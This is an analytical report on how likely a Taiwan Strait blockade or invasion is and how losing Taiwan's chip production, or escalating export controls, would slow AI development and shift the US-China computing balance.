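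During 2025, Metaculus forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of an invasion before 2028 from 20 percent to 10 percent in November. The China analyst Amanda Hsiao said in March 2026 that by purging its top military commanders, China's leadership had in effect set aside an invasion for at least two years. In May the Economist Intelligence Unit called a deliberate invasion unlikely, mainly because the United States might intervene. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* cites both opinions, along with a 2 percent chance on the betting site Polymarket of an invasion by the end of June 2026.

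Other sceptics think that an invasion would fail whenever China tried it. *Why an invasion of Taiwan would fail* (Quiggin, 2022) draws that lesson from Russia's difficulties in Ukraine. Alarming predictions also have a poor record. The former US national security adviser Robert O'Brien warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years, and in 2023 he again warned of one within two years. In a leaked 2023 memo, an American general wrote that he had a "gut" feeling the United States and China would be at war in 2025.

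However, a government can go to war badly prepared. China sent light infantry against much stronger American forces in Korea in 1950, and it fought India in 1962 just after a catastrophic famine. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, cites both cases but notes that Mao Zedong saw an immediate threat to China each time. It therefore expects Xi Jinping, China's leader, to hold back as long as Taiwan doesn't declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines. If that is right, the risk depends as much on politics in Taipei and Washington as on how many landing ships China has, which makes it hard to forecast years ahead.

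The likelihood of a Taiwan crisis matters to an AI developer deciding whether to prepare for one, because a 2 percent yearly risk justifies much less preparation than a 12 percent risk. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told the CSIS audience that people spend too much time estimating how likely each scenario is, since that depends on world events at the time. He may be right about navies, which have to prepare for a blockade anyway.

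### The unannounced drills of November 2026

These forecasts predate China's most recent show of force. In early November 2026, China held a large, unannounced exercise around Taiwan and across the western Pacific. A senior Taiwanese security official, speaking anonymously, said that more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels took part at one point, more than in "Justice Mission 2025", the last exercise China named (Lee and Blanchard 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*). The forces simulated attacks on cities, and a submarine fired an intercontinental ballistic missile from the Yellow Sea into mainland China.

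On November 12, while many of the ships were still at sea, Xi gave a major speech on Taiwan, urging peaceful "reunification" without mentioning force. About 70 vessels remained in the waters nearest China the next day. China said the aircraft carrier involved was on "routine" exercises aimed at no country.

The speech and the ships are compatible, because a government that hopes Taiwan will give in without a fight has reason both to offer peace and to show its strength. Xi was also about to host a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where he expected to meet President Trump, and a foreign intelligence source thought China kept quiet about the drills to avoid a diplomatic backlash. The details come mostly from Taiwanese officials, who have an interest in alarming other governments, and China's defense ministry didn't respond to questions.

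The drills make exercises less useful as warning signs, because a drill that China never announces or names is even harder to tell from the start of a blockade. But the drills don't show that an attack is near, since China normally holds exercises late in the year, when the weather is calmer.

### Which comes first?

A simple calculation puts the risk of war and the arrival of transformative AI on the same scale. Suppose that war has a constant yearly rate *w* and transformative AI has a constant yearly rate *a*, and that neither affects the other. In any short period, the chances of the two events are then in the ratio *w* to *a*. When one of them finally happens, the chance that it is war is:

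*w* / (*w* + *a*)

If the rate is 4 percent for war and 20 percent for transformative AI, war comes first with probability 4/24, or about 17 percent. Slower AI progress leaves more time for a war to come first, so if the rate for transformative AI is only 10 percent, the probability rises to 4/14, or about 29 percent.

These results cover all future years, while most safety plans look only a few years ahead. To find the chance that war comes first and also comes within *T* years, multiply by the chance that at least one of the two events happens in that time:

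*w* / (*w* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*w* + *a*)*T*))

In the first example, the chance that something happens within four years is about 62 percent. Multiplying that by 17 percent gives about 10 percent.

| Yearly rate of the crisis | Yearly rate of transformative AI | Crisis first, at any time | Crisis first, within 4 years | AI first, within 4 years | Neither within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
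| 4% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 51% | 38% |
| 4% | 10% | 29% | 12% | 31% | 57% |
| 12% | 20% | 38% | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| 12% | 10% | 55% | 32% | 27% | 41% |

These rates are all illustrative. The 4 percent is a little below the Metaculus rate for an invasion and about twice the rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 2023 forecast implies for wars that would delay AI. The 12 percent matches the Metaculus forecast for a blockade and may be much too high. Transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within about three and a half years at a 20 percent rate, and within about seven years at a 10 percent rate.

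Over a four-year plan, the risk depends much more on which events count as a crisis than on how soon transformative AI arrives. Halving the arrival rate for AI raises the four-year risk only from 10 to 12 percent in the top half of the table, while counting blockades at the Metaculus rate nearly triples it. The first step toward a better estimate is therefore to decide which events would break the plan.

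The assumption of constant rates is doubtful for both events. The earlier Metaculus forecasts for 2028, 2030 and 2035 imply a yearly invasion risk of about 8 percent in 2026 and 2027 but only about 3 percent in the early 2030s. The risk may be higher in those first two years partly because China's military reportedly aims to be ready for a Taiwan conflict by 2027, its centenary. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* adds that China's leaders may want to act before slower growth and an aging population weaken the country, and that Xi, in his seventies, probably wants to take Taiwan in his lifetime. However, the purge of senior commanders is a reason to expect a later date. The rate for transformative AI probably rises over time, since each advance leaves less to do. If so, a war that comes before transformative AI is more likely to come early, while the rate for AI is still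 low.

The two events may also affect each other. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in exactly five years. A steady annual risk of 4 percent gives an 18 percent chance of war before then. If the approach of transformative AI tripled the annual risk in the last two years, the chance would rise to 30 percent.

### Could AI give China a reason to attack?

A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Applied to AI, the argument is that China might attack Taiwan to stop the United States from building transformative AI first. It needs five premises:

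1. The first country with transformative AI will gain a large and lasting advantage. This is plausible, but it depends on how long the lead lasts. A country that is six months ahead has to turn its AI into military or economic power before its rival catches up.
2. China's leaders believe this and think that the United States is close. There is little public sign of it so far. When Xi met Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". On AI, the two governments agreed that safety measures were important and planned further talks. A dramatic announcement by an American company could change Chinese views quickly, though.
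3. China can't catch up or reach an acceptable agreement. China's position has improved in this respect. The gap between American and Chinese models has appeared to narrow since May 2026, and most observers measure it in months. A country that is catching up has less reason to gamble on a war.
4. Attacking Taiwan would stop the United States in time. An attack on chip supply does the most damage if it comes years before transformative AI, but at that stage China's leaders have the least reason to think AI is worth a war. Later, when the danger is obvious, many of the chips that matter will already be running in American data centers.
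5. War would cost China less than losing the race. In the invasion games China usually lost much of its navy and failed to take the island. Its leaders would have to fear American AI more than a defeat that could threaten their own hold on power.

The argument is weakest on timing. But multiplying the five probabilities would understate the danger, a complaint critics also made about Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast. The probabilities are linked, because leaders who became convinced that American AI was about to end their rule would also accept greater losses and worse odds.

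China would also have less drastic options than a war over Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argue that a country trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with cyberattacks on the project's data centers and bomb the centers if that failed. Because each side knows this, neither should dare to attempt a monopoly. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed.

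If this deterrence works, it lowers the risk to Taiwan, because China could stop a threatening project without invading the island and the United States would have a reason not to start one. The authors also want the United States to make more of its own AI chips because it depends so heavily on Taiwan.

Critics have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a breakthrough inside a data center may leave no outward sign, so a rival could strike too late or react to a breakthrough that hasn't happened. AI also improves gradually, which makes it hard to agree on when sabotage becomes justified. And a project that has copies of its models and spreads its work over many sites might recover from an attack in weeks.

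Supporters can answer that even a modest chance of losing a very expensive data center might be enough to make a government negotiate, and that governments could tell each other in advance which projects they would regard as threats. Those warnings would help establish where to draw the line, but they would do little to prevent escalation. A country whose data centers came under attack might retaliate somewhere else, and Taiwan is an obvious place for China to do so. This happens in the scenario where China blockades the island in 2034 after American cyberattacks.

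### Do chips protect Taiwan?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. The usual argument is that China and the United States would both lose so much if the fabs stopped that China would hesitate to attack and the United States would be more willing to defend the island.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think this misidentifies what protects Taiwan. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China could capture its fabs and take the lead in chipmaking. But TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest patterns, as well as chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States. These supplies would stop if China conquered Taiwan. Pham and Scholten contrast chipmaking with oil, which Japan could simply seize in Indonesia during the Second World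 War.

The prospect that nobody could run the fabs after an invasion is a good reason not to invade to capture them. It does not deter an attacker who wants to deny chips to the United States, because disabled fabs would achieve that. It also does little to deter an attacker who wants Taiwan for other reasons.

Even in economic terms, the shield depends on what leaders expect. Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while governments expect it to continue. A government that relies heavily on a trading partner and expects to lose access may decide to fight while it still can. By that reasoning, export controls could weaken the shield, because China has less to lose from Taiwan's fabs stopping if it can't buy their best chips. China may also be choosing to rely less on those fabs. Its regulators have considered barring companies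 such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted Taiwan long before modern AI existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to bringing it under Communist Party rule. They also steer Chinese companies away from Taiwan's fabs, which would be odd if the fabs were their main reason for wanting the island.

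American dependence on Taiwan has grown with the AI industry. Nvidia's newest computing platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers on the island, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new American fabs will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, given shortages of workers and water.

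This evidence is stronger on China's motives than on its behavior. China wanted Taiwan before AI, but AI could still affect when it acts. If the Chinese government came to fear American AI, it might see the island's fabs as the easiest target. For now, AI seems more likely to change how the United States responds to a crisis than to make China start one.

A stronger American interest in Taiwan could help prevent a war, because the prospect of American intervention is one of the main things deterring China. That interest could also make any war larger. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's $250 billion investment in Arizona may give the United States an economic stake in protecting Taiwan. He thinks guarding fabs would be a poor reason to fight a nuclear-armed China near its own coast. If the United States stayed out, the blockade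 games suggest that Taiwan would eventually have to accept China's terms, and China would then have a say in who receives the island's chips.

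## How far would losing Taiwan's chips slow AI, and whom would it hurt most?

If the supply of new AI chips fell by four-fifths for two years, the world's AI computing power would end up about a year and a half behind schedule. AI progress would probably be delayed less, perhaps by about a year, because researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. The United States would lose the most chips, since it buys the most, but it would keep a large lead over China for at least the first year. A settlement that gave China a large share of Taiwan's output could erode that lead much faster than destroying the fabs would.

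### What the AI industry buys from Taiwan

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors, close to the 92 percent that Fortune (2023) reported. Taiwan's own share is a little lower because some of TSMC's advanced fabs are now in Arizona. Taiwan has a much smaller share of the world's capacity for chips of all kinds, at 22 percent, behind South Korea's 28 percent, according to an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware.

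AI takes a far larger share of some chip supplies than of others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American chip designers that buy nearly all high-bandwidth memory also took over 90 percent of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers. In a shortage, a fab could therefore give AI companies some of the wafers meant for phones, but it could divert almost no advanced packaging from other customers.

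Taiwanese companies also do much of the work that follows chipmaking. AMD relies on Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec for its new Helios system, and on the packaging specialists ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Assembling servers takes less specialized equipment than making chips, so Taiwanese companies could probably move server assembly abroad sooner than TSMC could move a fab.

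### What Arizona, Samsung and Intel could replace

TSMC's overseas fabs now produce chips in high volume, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. But the processors made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging and, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (early 2026), for testing. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore interrupt the Arizona supply too, even though the fab there would be safe and fully powered.

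Other companies could package some of those processors. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia has used the American company Amkor to package H200 chips meant for China. Intel has its own packaging method, which Google and Amazon have begun to use for their AI chips. Packaging capacity can also grow quickly. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, from under 40,000 wafers a month to around 70,000. An American packaging plant might therefore add more to chip supply in a crisis than another American fab that still had to send its processors to Taiwan for packaging.

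TSMC plans eight to twelve facilities in the United States, including packaging plants, according to Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. The company planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Wei expected that spending to add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027.

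Samsung and Intel are the only other chipmakers close to TSMC's level. Samsung has entered Nvidia's data center supply chain and won orders for two of Tesla's AI chips, though Tesla is also having TSMC make them. Intel has strong backing from the US government. Neither could quickly take over production of Nvidia's current processors, because getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years, as Stratechery points out.

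TSMC's competitors made about 10 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, while AI chips used 12 percent. Those competitors could nearly have met AI's demand if chip designs had been interchangeable and phone makers had given up their share. Each year there are fewer phone wafers to divert, because most of the leading AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 percent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

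Diverting wafers from phones to AI chips would help after a partial loss, such as damage to one fab. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, if the memory and packaging were available. TSMC has little other spare capacity. The group expects it to run its 3-nanometer lines above their rated limit in the second half of 2026 and to remain short of capacity for two years.

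### How each kind of crisis would stop production

Fabs need uninterrupted electricity, and Taiwan imports most of the fuel for its power plants by sea. In the CSIS blockade games, the island's natural gas lasted only about 10 days, though its coal and oil lasted longer. The government could keep the fabs running for a while by cutting power to other users first, but not once there was only enough electricity for emergency services.

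Fabs are slow to restart even if nothing has broken. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July 2026 that a fab usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal after a shutdown (何, 2026, *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險*). He thought cutting off Taiwan's energy completely could do more economic damage than the Great Depression.

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs rejected the warning on July 19, saying that Taiwan had coped with strong earthquakes, the pandemic's disruption of global shipping and several international energy crises. Taiwan's fabs do recover quickly from earthquakes, but tankers can still reach port after an earthquake, so that record gives little idea of how the fabs would fare without fuel. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reports that on July 27 the government brought forward its planning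 for winter oil and gas because the conflict in the Middle East had spread to the Red Sea. Supplies were stable at the time. Planning ahead is a sensible response to late tankers, but it would help for only a limited time if no tankers came.

In a long blockade, a fab would probably lose power first. It would also use up its stocks of imported chemicals and spare parts. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so they might still get out if the blockade stopped only ships. However, airlines are unlikely to keep flying through an area where China is firing missiles.

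TSMC's reliance on foreign technicians is another weak point. The printing machines it buys from the Dutch company ASML need constant maintenance. In a 2023 report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason think that the machines might not work for even a day without someone to manage them. If the Dutch government told its citizens to leave Taiwan at the start of a crisis, production could suffer before China stopped any ships.

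In an invasion, Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs, or TSMC could make them unusable. According to Tom's Hardware, the company has added a way to disable its most advanced chip-printing machines remotely. Yadav and Reason concluded that a Taiwanese threat to demolish the fabs is not very credible, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own economy and probably wouldn't deter China anyway. They thought quiet sabotage was more likely. A fab that looked intact after a war might therefore be useless to whoever held it.

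The engineers may be harder to replace than the buildings. Evacuating them would keep their knowledge from China and could help TSMC expand in Arizona. But Yadav and Reason doubted that an evacuation would happen, partly because someone would first have to work out who is irreplaceable.

| Crisis | What would stop production | If it ended after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Perhaps nothing, unless shipowners stayed away and fuel ran low | Deliveries could resume almost at once |
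| Blockade | Loss of power, then shortages of chemicals and parts | At least three more months to restart undamaged fabs |
| Seizure of outlying islands | Nothing directly, though foreign technicians might leave | Little lasting loss |
| Invasion | Damage, sabotage and loss of staff | Years of reduced output |

### How far behind would computing power fall?

Chips already in data centers outside Taiwan would keep running through any of these crises. A crisis in Taiwan would reduce deliveries of new chips, so the number in use would grow more slowly.

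Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and the total normally triples each year, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it did in 2025. The total would be 300 units after one year and 900 after two. If a crisis cut new supply to 40 units a year, a fifth of the 200 normally added in the first year, the total would be 140 after one year and 180 after two.

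The delay is the difference between the time that has passed and the time normal growth would have needed to reach the same total. If *S* is the total after *t* years and *g* is the normal yearly growth factor, then:

delay = *t* − ln(*S* / 100) / ln(*g*)

If the total normally tripled each year, the world would have reached 140 units after about 0.3 years, so it is 0.7 years behind at the end of the first year. It would have reached 180 units after about half a year, so it is 1.5 years behind at the end of the second year.

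Growth has slowed a little since 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow just as fast. The table uses 2.5 for both growth rates and shows several sizes of loss.

| New supply each year | Total after 1 year | Delay | Total after 2 years | Delay |
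|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 250 | None | 625 | None |
| Half the first year's plan (75) | 175 | 0.4 years | 250 | 1.0 years |
| A fifth of it (30) | 130 | 0.7 years | 160 | 1.5 years |
| None | 100 | 1.0 year | 100 | 2.0 years |

The slower growth rate hardly changes the delay, which depends much more on how much supply survives and for how long. A cut to a fifth is a guess at what Arizona, Samsung and Intel could provide once other companies had taken over the packaging. Supply could be lower in the first months, when no one could package Arizona's processors.

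A short blockade would do much less harm. Suppose a blockade lasted three months, restarting the fabs took another three, and nobody got new AI chips during that half-year. If production then returned to its planned level, the world would be about three and a half months behind at the end of the first year and less than six weeks behind at the end of the second. The delay shrinks because later production is so much larger. This is optimistic, since a blockade would probably also delay the new fabs that the planned growth depends on.

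Data centers would also have some chips waiting to be installed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of those were running, and installing the rest would have increased the running total by a quarter even if every fab had stopped. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, so some of the uninstalled chips could be in half-built servers in Taiwan.

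### From fewer chips to slower AI

Chips fail, and replacements would be scarce. If 5 percent failed each year (an illustrative rate), the total in the one-fifth case would reach 149 rather than 160 after two years. That would add only about a month to the delay, and owners could offset some of it by keeping chips they had meant to retire. But if supply stopped completely, the same failures would make the total shrink.

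Raw computing power understates part of the loss, because new chips also have faster memory and better connections, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If new supply were cut to a fifth, 100 units of capacity for running agents would grow to 172 after a year instead of the expected 460.

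Better algorithms would offset some of the slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from better hardware, but much of it does not depend on new chips.

Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost chips. Suppose they normally triple the useful work done by each chip every year. If the number of chips normally grows 2.5 times a year, useful computing power grows 7.5 times. If chip supply fell to a fifth and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, AI would be about 0.3 years behind after one year and 0.7 years behind after two. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so their work would probably slow too. If algorithms only doubled the useful work each year during the crisis, the delays would be about 0.5 and 1.1 years.

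These figures assume that everyone keeps the same share of the chips, which is unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. If a company with 12 percent doubled its share to 24 percent while the total grew by only 30 percent, it would have 2.6 times as much computing power as before. That would still be a slowdown for OpenAI, whose computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, but a far milder one than for the world as a whole.

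Companies were already competing for chips in this way in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data center, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. AI chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, without any blockade. In a severe shortage, prices would rise much further, and universities and small companies would be among the first to lose access.

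Leading developers could also move chips between uses. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve customers, 30 for research and 10 to train its next model. By moving 10 units from customers to training, it could double the computing power for the new model and lose only a sixth of its capacity to serve customers. The public might then see AI products become slower and more expensive while companies' strongest internal models improved almost as fast as before.

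Leading developers that rent most of their chips are more exposed than those that own them. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from such companies. Their contracts would protect them at first, but once the contracts expired, Google, for example, would have to choose between renting chips to Anthropic and using them for its own models.

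A financial crash could make the shortage last longer. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated before 2024 that a blockade alone would cost the world economy $2 trillion. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to use savings or borrow to keep expanding, and lenders might be reluctant to lend after a shock that large.

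A crash would make little difference to AI at first, because companies would have money for chips that nobody could deliver. The harm would come later, when someone had to pay for new fabs. Wei told investors in January 2026 that even the existing expansion plans made him "very nervous", because a fab loses a lot of money if demand for its chips disappears. Governments could take on some of that risk, and a war would give them a strong reason to.

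### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates of the recovery time range from months to more than a decade, largely because they measure different things. Gelsinger's 90 days is the time needed to restart an undamaged fab that has its staff and supplies. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two much longer estimates. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from 2022, is that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

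Most other estimates lie between those two. Wei's estimate of two to three years assumes a company that already knows how to build a fab. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* says a single advanced fab takes three to five years to build and costs over $20 billion, assuming the builder can get workers, materials and equipment. An expert cited by Tom's Hardware warned that one well-placed missile could make it impossible to buy a new iPhone for three years.

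The 20-month figure is for catching up with TSMC's technology. A company could match TSMC's chips in quality and still make far too few of them. The 15-year figure is about the output of the whole industry, including the many fabs outside Taiwan that depend on Taiwanese materials. Replacing those suppliers and training a new generation of engineers could well take more than a decade.

The estimates also make different assumptions about engineers and equipment. If most of TSMC's engineers left Taiwan to work in Arizona, Japan and South Korea, new fabs could produce usable chips much sooner. If the engineers stayed, other companies would have to rediscover methods that TSMC keeps secret. TSMC owned about half of ASML's machines in 2023, according to Yadav and Reason, so ASML would have to build many replacements even if it sold to no one else.

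AI chip production could recover well before the rest of the chip industry because it needs only a modest share of the wafers and AI chip buyers can pay more than phone makers can. Once the packaging problem was solved, production might return to its pre-crisis level within two to four years of the fabs' destruction, as long as engineers and toolmakers were available. That range is a judgment based on how long it takes to build a fab. Without the engineers, recovery could take much longer.

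In the meantime, developers could have AI chips made with older manufacturing processes. Yadav and Reason estimated that training a leading model on such chips might cost up to 10 to 20 times as much. A government might pay that for one important model, but few companies could afford it for all their AI work.

AI would remain behind its old schedule even after chip production returned to its pre-crisis level. If supply stayed at a fifth of that level for three years, then returned to it and grew 2.5-fold a year as before, the world would still be almost three years behind in computing power five years after the attack. Catching up would require production to grow faster than it did before the crisis, which would be difficult because the industry was already expanding as fast as it could.

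### Would the United States or China lose more?

The United States starts far ahead of China in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

A blockade of a few months would hardly change this ratio. Each country would still have nearly all the chips it had installed before the crisis. American companies would miss more deliveries because they had ordered more, while China would keep receiving chips from its own fabs. But the US government would almost certainly stop AI chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling, so China would lose most of its foreign supply too.

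The longer a blockade lasted, the more the balance between the United States and China would depend on how fast each could expand its own chip production. The same would be true if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed. The United States would have TSMC's Arizona fabs and Intel. It might also have Samsung, though an analyst cited by Tom's Hardware expects an invasion of Taiwan to disrupt South Korea's chipmakers too. That would hurt the United States especially, because most of its high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. China's chips are less advanced, but its fabs are on the mainland, and stopping them would probably require the United States to bomb them.

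Suppose that after the destruction of the fabs the United States could add 20 units a year and China 5, starting from 72 and 10. After one year, the American lead would have fallen only from about 7:1 to about 6:1. If neither country expanded production, the lead would still be about 5:1 after three years. But if China doubled its output each year while American output stayed flat, the lead would shrink to about 3:1 over the same period. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also argues that the balance would depend on how quickly each country expanded production.

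Either government could try to slow the other down. China could use cyberattacks against American fabs, and the United States would probably retaliate in kind. If both succeeded, neither would get many new chips, and the larger American stock of chips would become the main advantage. China could also restrict other supplies. Lawfare notes that it has already used export controls on rare earth metals and magnets to pressure American supply chains.

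A settlement could change the balance more than the destruction of the fabs would. China might blockade Taiwan or seize an outlying island, then offer to stop in return for access to Taiwan's chips. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario, set in August 2027, in which China uses military pressure to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without invading. The United States might also agree to loosen its export controls, especially if its leaders did not yet think advanced AI was very important.

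In that case, Taiwan's fabs would keep working at full capacity, but more of their chips would go to China. The table compares the possible outcomes after one year. It assumes that a settlement would give the United States half of the new chips and China 40 percent.

| Outcome after one year | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 180 | 25 | 7 to 1 |
| Six months without new chips | 138 | 19 | 7 to 1 |
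| Fabs destroyed | 92 | 15 | 6 to 1 |
| Settlement that gives China access | 147 | 70 | 2 to 1 |

The United States would have far more computing power after such a settlement than if the fabs were destroyed, but its lead over China would be much smaller. American companies that mainly wanted chips would prefer the settlement, while officials who cared most about staying ahead of China might not. The 40 percent figure is an assumption, and China would need American permission and enough data centers to use that many chips within a year.

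A settlement would also be easier to reverse than the loss of the fabs. TSMC would still depend on foreign suppliers, whose governments could cut it off if China demanded too much. But Yadav and Reason doubt governments could keep up such sanctions for long, because the sanctions would be very costly for everyone involved.

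## What happens to AI development when chip export controls escalate?

Tighter chip export controls slow AI developers in China but barely affect American developers' chip supply. Escalation would affect American developers mainly through Chinese retaliation, or because their safety plans depend on a lead of a certain size over China. Governments have withdrawn or suspended several of these measures within months, so most new controls are ordinary policy that a plan can absorb. A control becomes a shock when it removes something a plan needs faster than anyone can replace it and when neither government has a reason to back down soon.

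### How a chip control works

US officials decide which chips to control mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Since late 2023, exporters have needed a license to send China any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Another limit, on performance per unit area of silicon, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine to get around the TPP limit.

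A license permits a particular sale. Exporters apply for one from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau's review policy matters as much as the performance threshold. It refuses nearly every application under a "presumption of denial" but may approve many under case-by-case review, so it can allow or block chip sales to China without changing the threshold.

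The controls also cover many goods made outside the United States. The US government claims authority over chips that foreign fabs make with American machines or software, which every advanced fab uses, so it can stop TSMC from making a powerful AI chip for a Chinese designer. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the December 2024 rule extended this authority to more foreign-made goods and added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled items. Samsung lost its Chinese customers for that memory as a result.

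Limits on chipmaking tools work more slowly than a ban on chips, which reduces what Chinese developers can buy this year. A Chinese fab can keep running the machines it already has, but it struggles to buy better ones or enough to expand, so a ban on tools reduces what it can make several years from now.

### From October 2022 to the reversals of 2025

The US government first restricted both advanced AI chips and the tools for making them on October 7, 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The original chip limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling in China by making special models with slower connections.

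A year later the Bureau issued new rules to close such loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 was half the new limit, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips across most of the world and for the weights of certain AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It didn't replace the rule for another eighteen months. In the meantime, companies were unsure whether some older requirements still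 applied, including the license requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't confirm that those subsidiaries still needed licenses until May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Policy toward China itself changed direction several times in 2025. In April the US government required a license for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it let them resume. At the end of September it expanded its trade blacklist to include companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that expansion for a year. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, if the government received a quarter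 of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations in January, and the government collects its share through the tariff on the H200 that took effect the same week. By June 2026 the government was applying export controls to AI models as well.

A Chinese developer that made a two-year plan in March 2025 would have lost access to its best legal chip in April, regained it in July, and learned in December that it might be able to buy a much better one.

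### How China has answered

In April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export several rare earths, metals needed to make cars and semiconductors. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. China mines and refines most of the world's supply, so manufacturers could not easily buy the metals elsewhere.

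Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea that autumn. Trump lowered tariffs, and Xi agreed to pause rare-earth controls, resume buying American soybeans and crack down on the ingredients of fentanyl. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to January 10, 2027. But a government can suspend a control on paper and still approve few licenses. A year after the original deal, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

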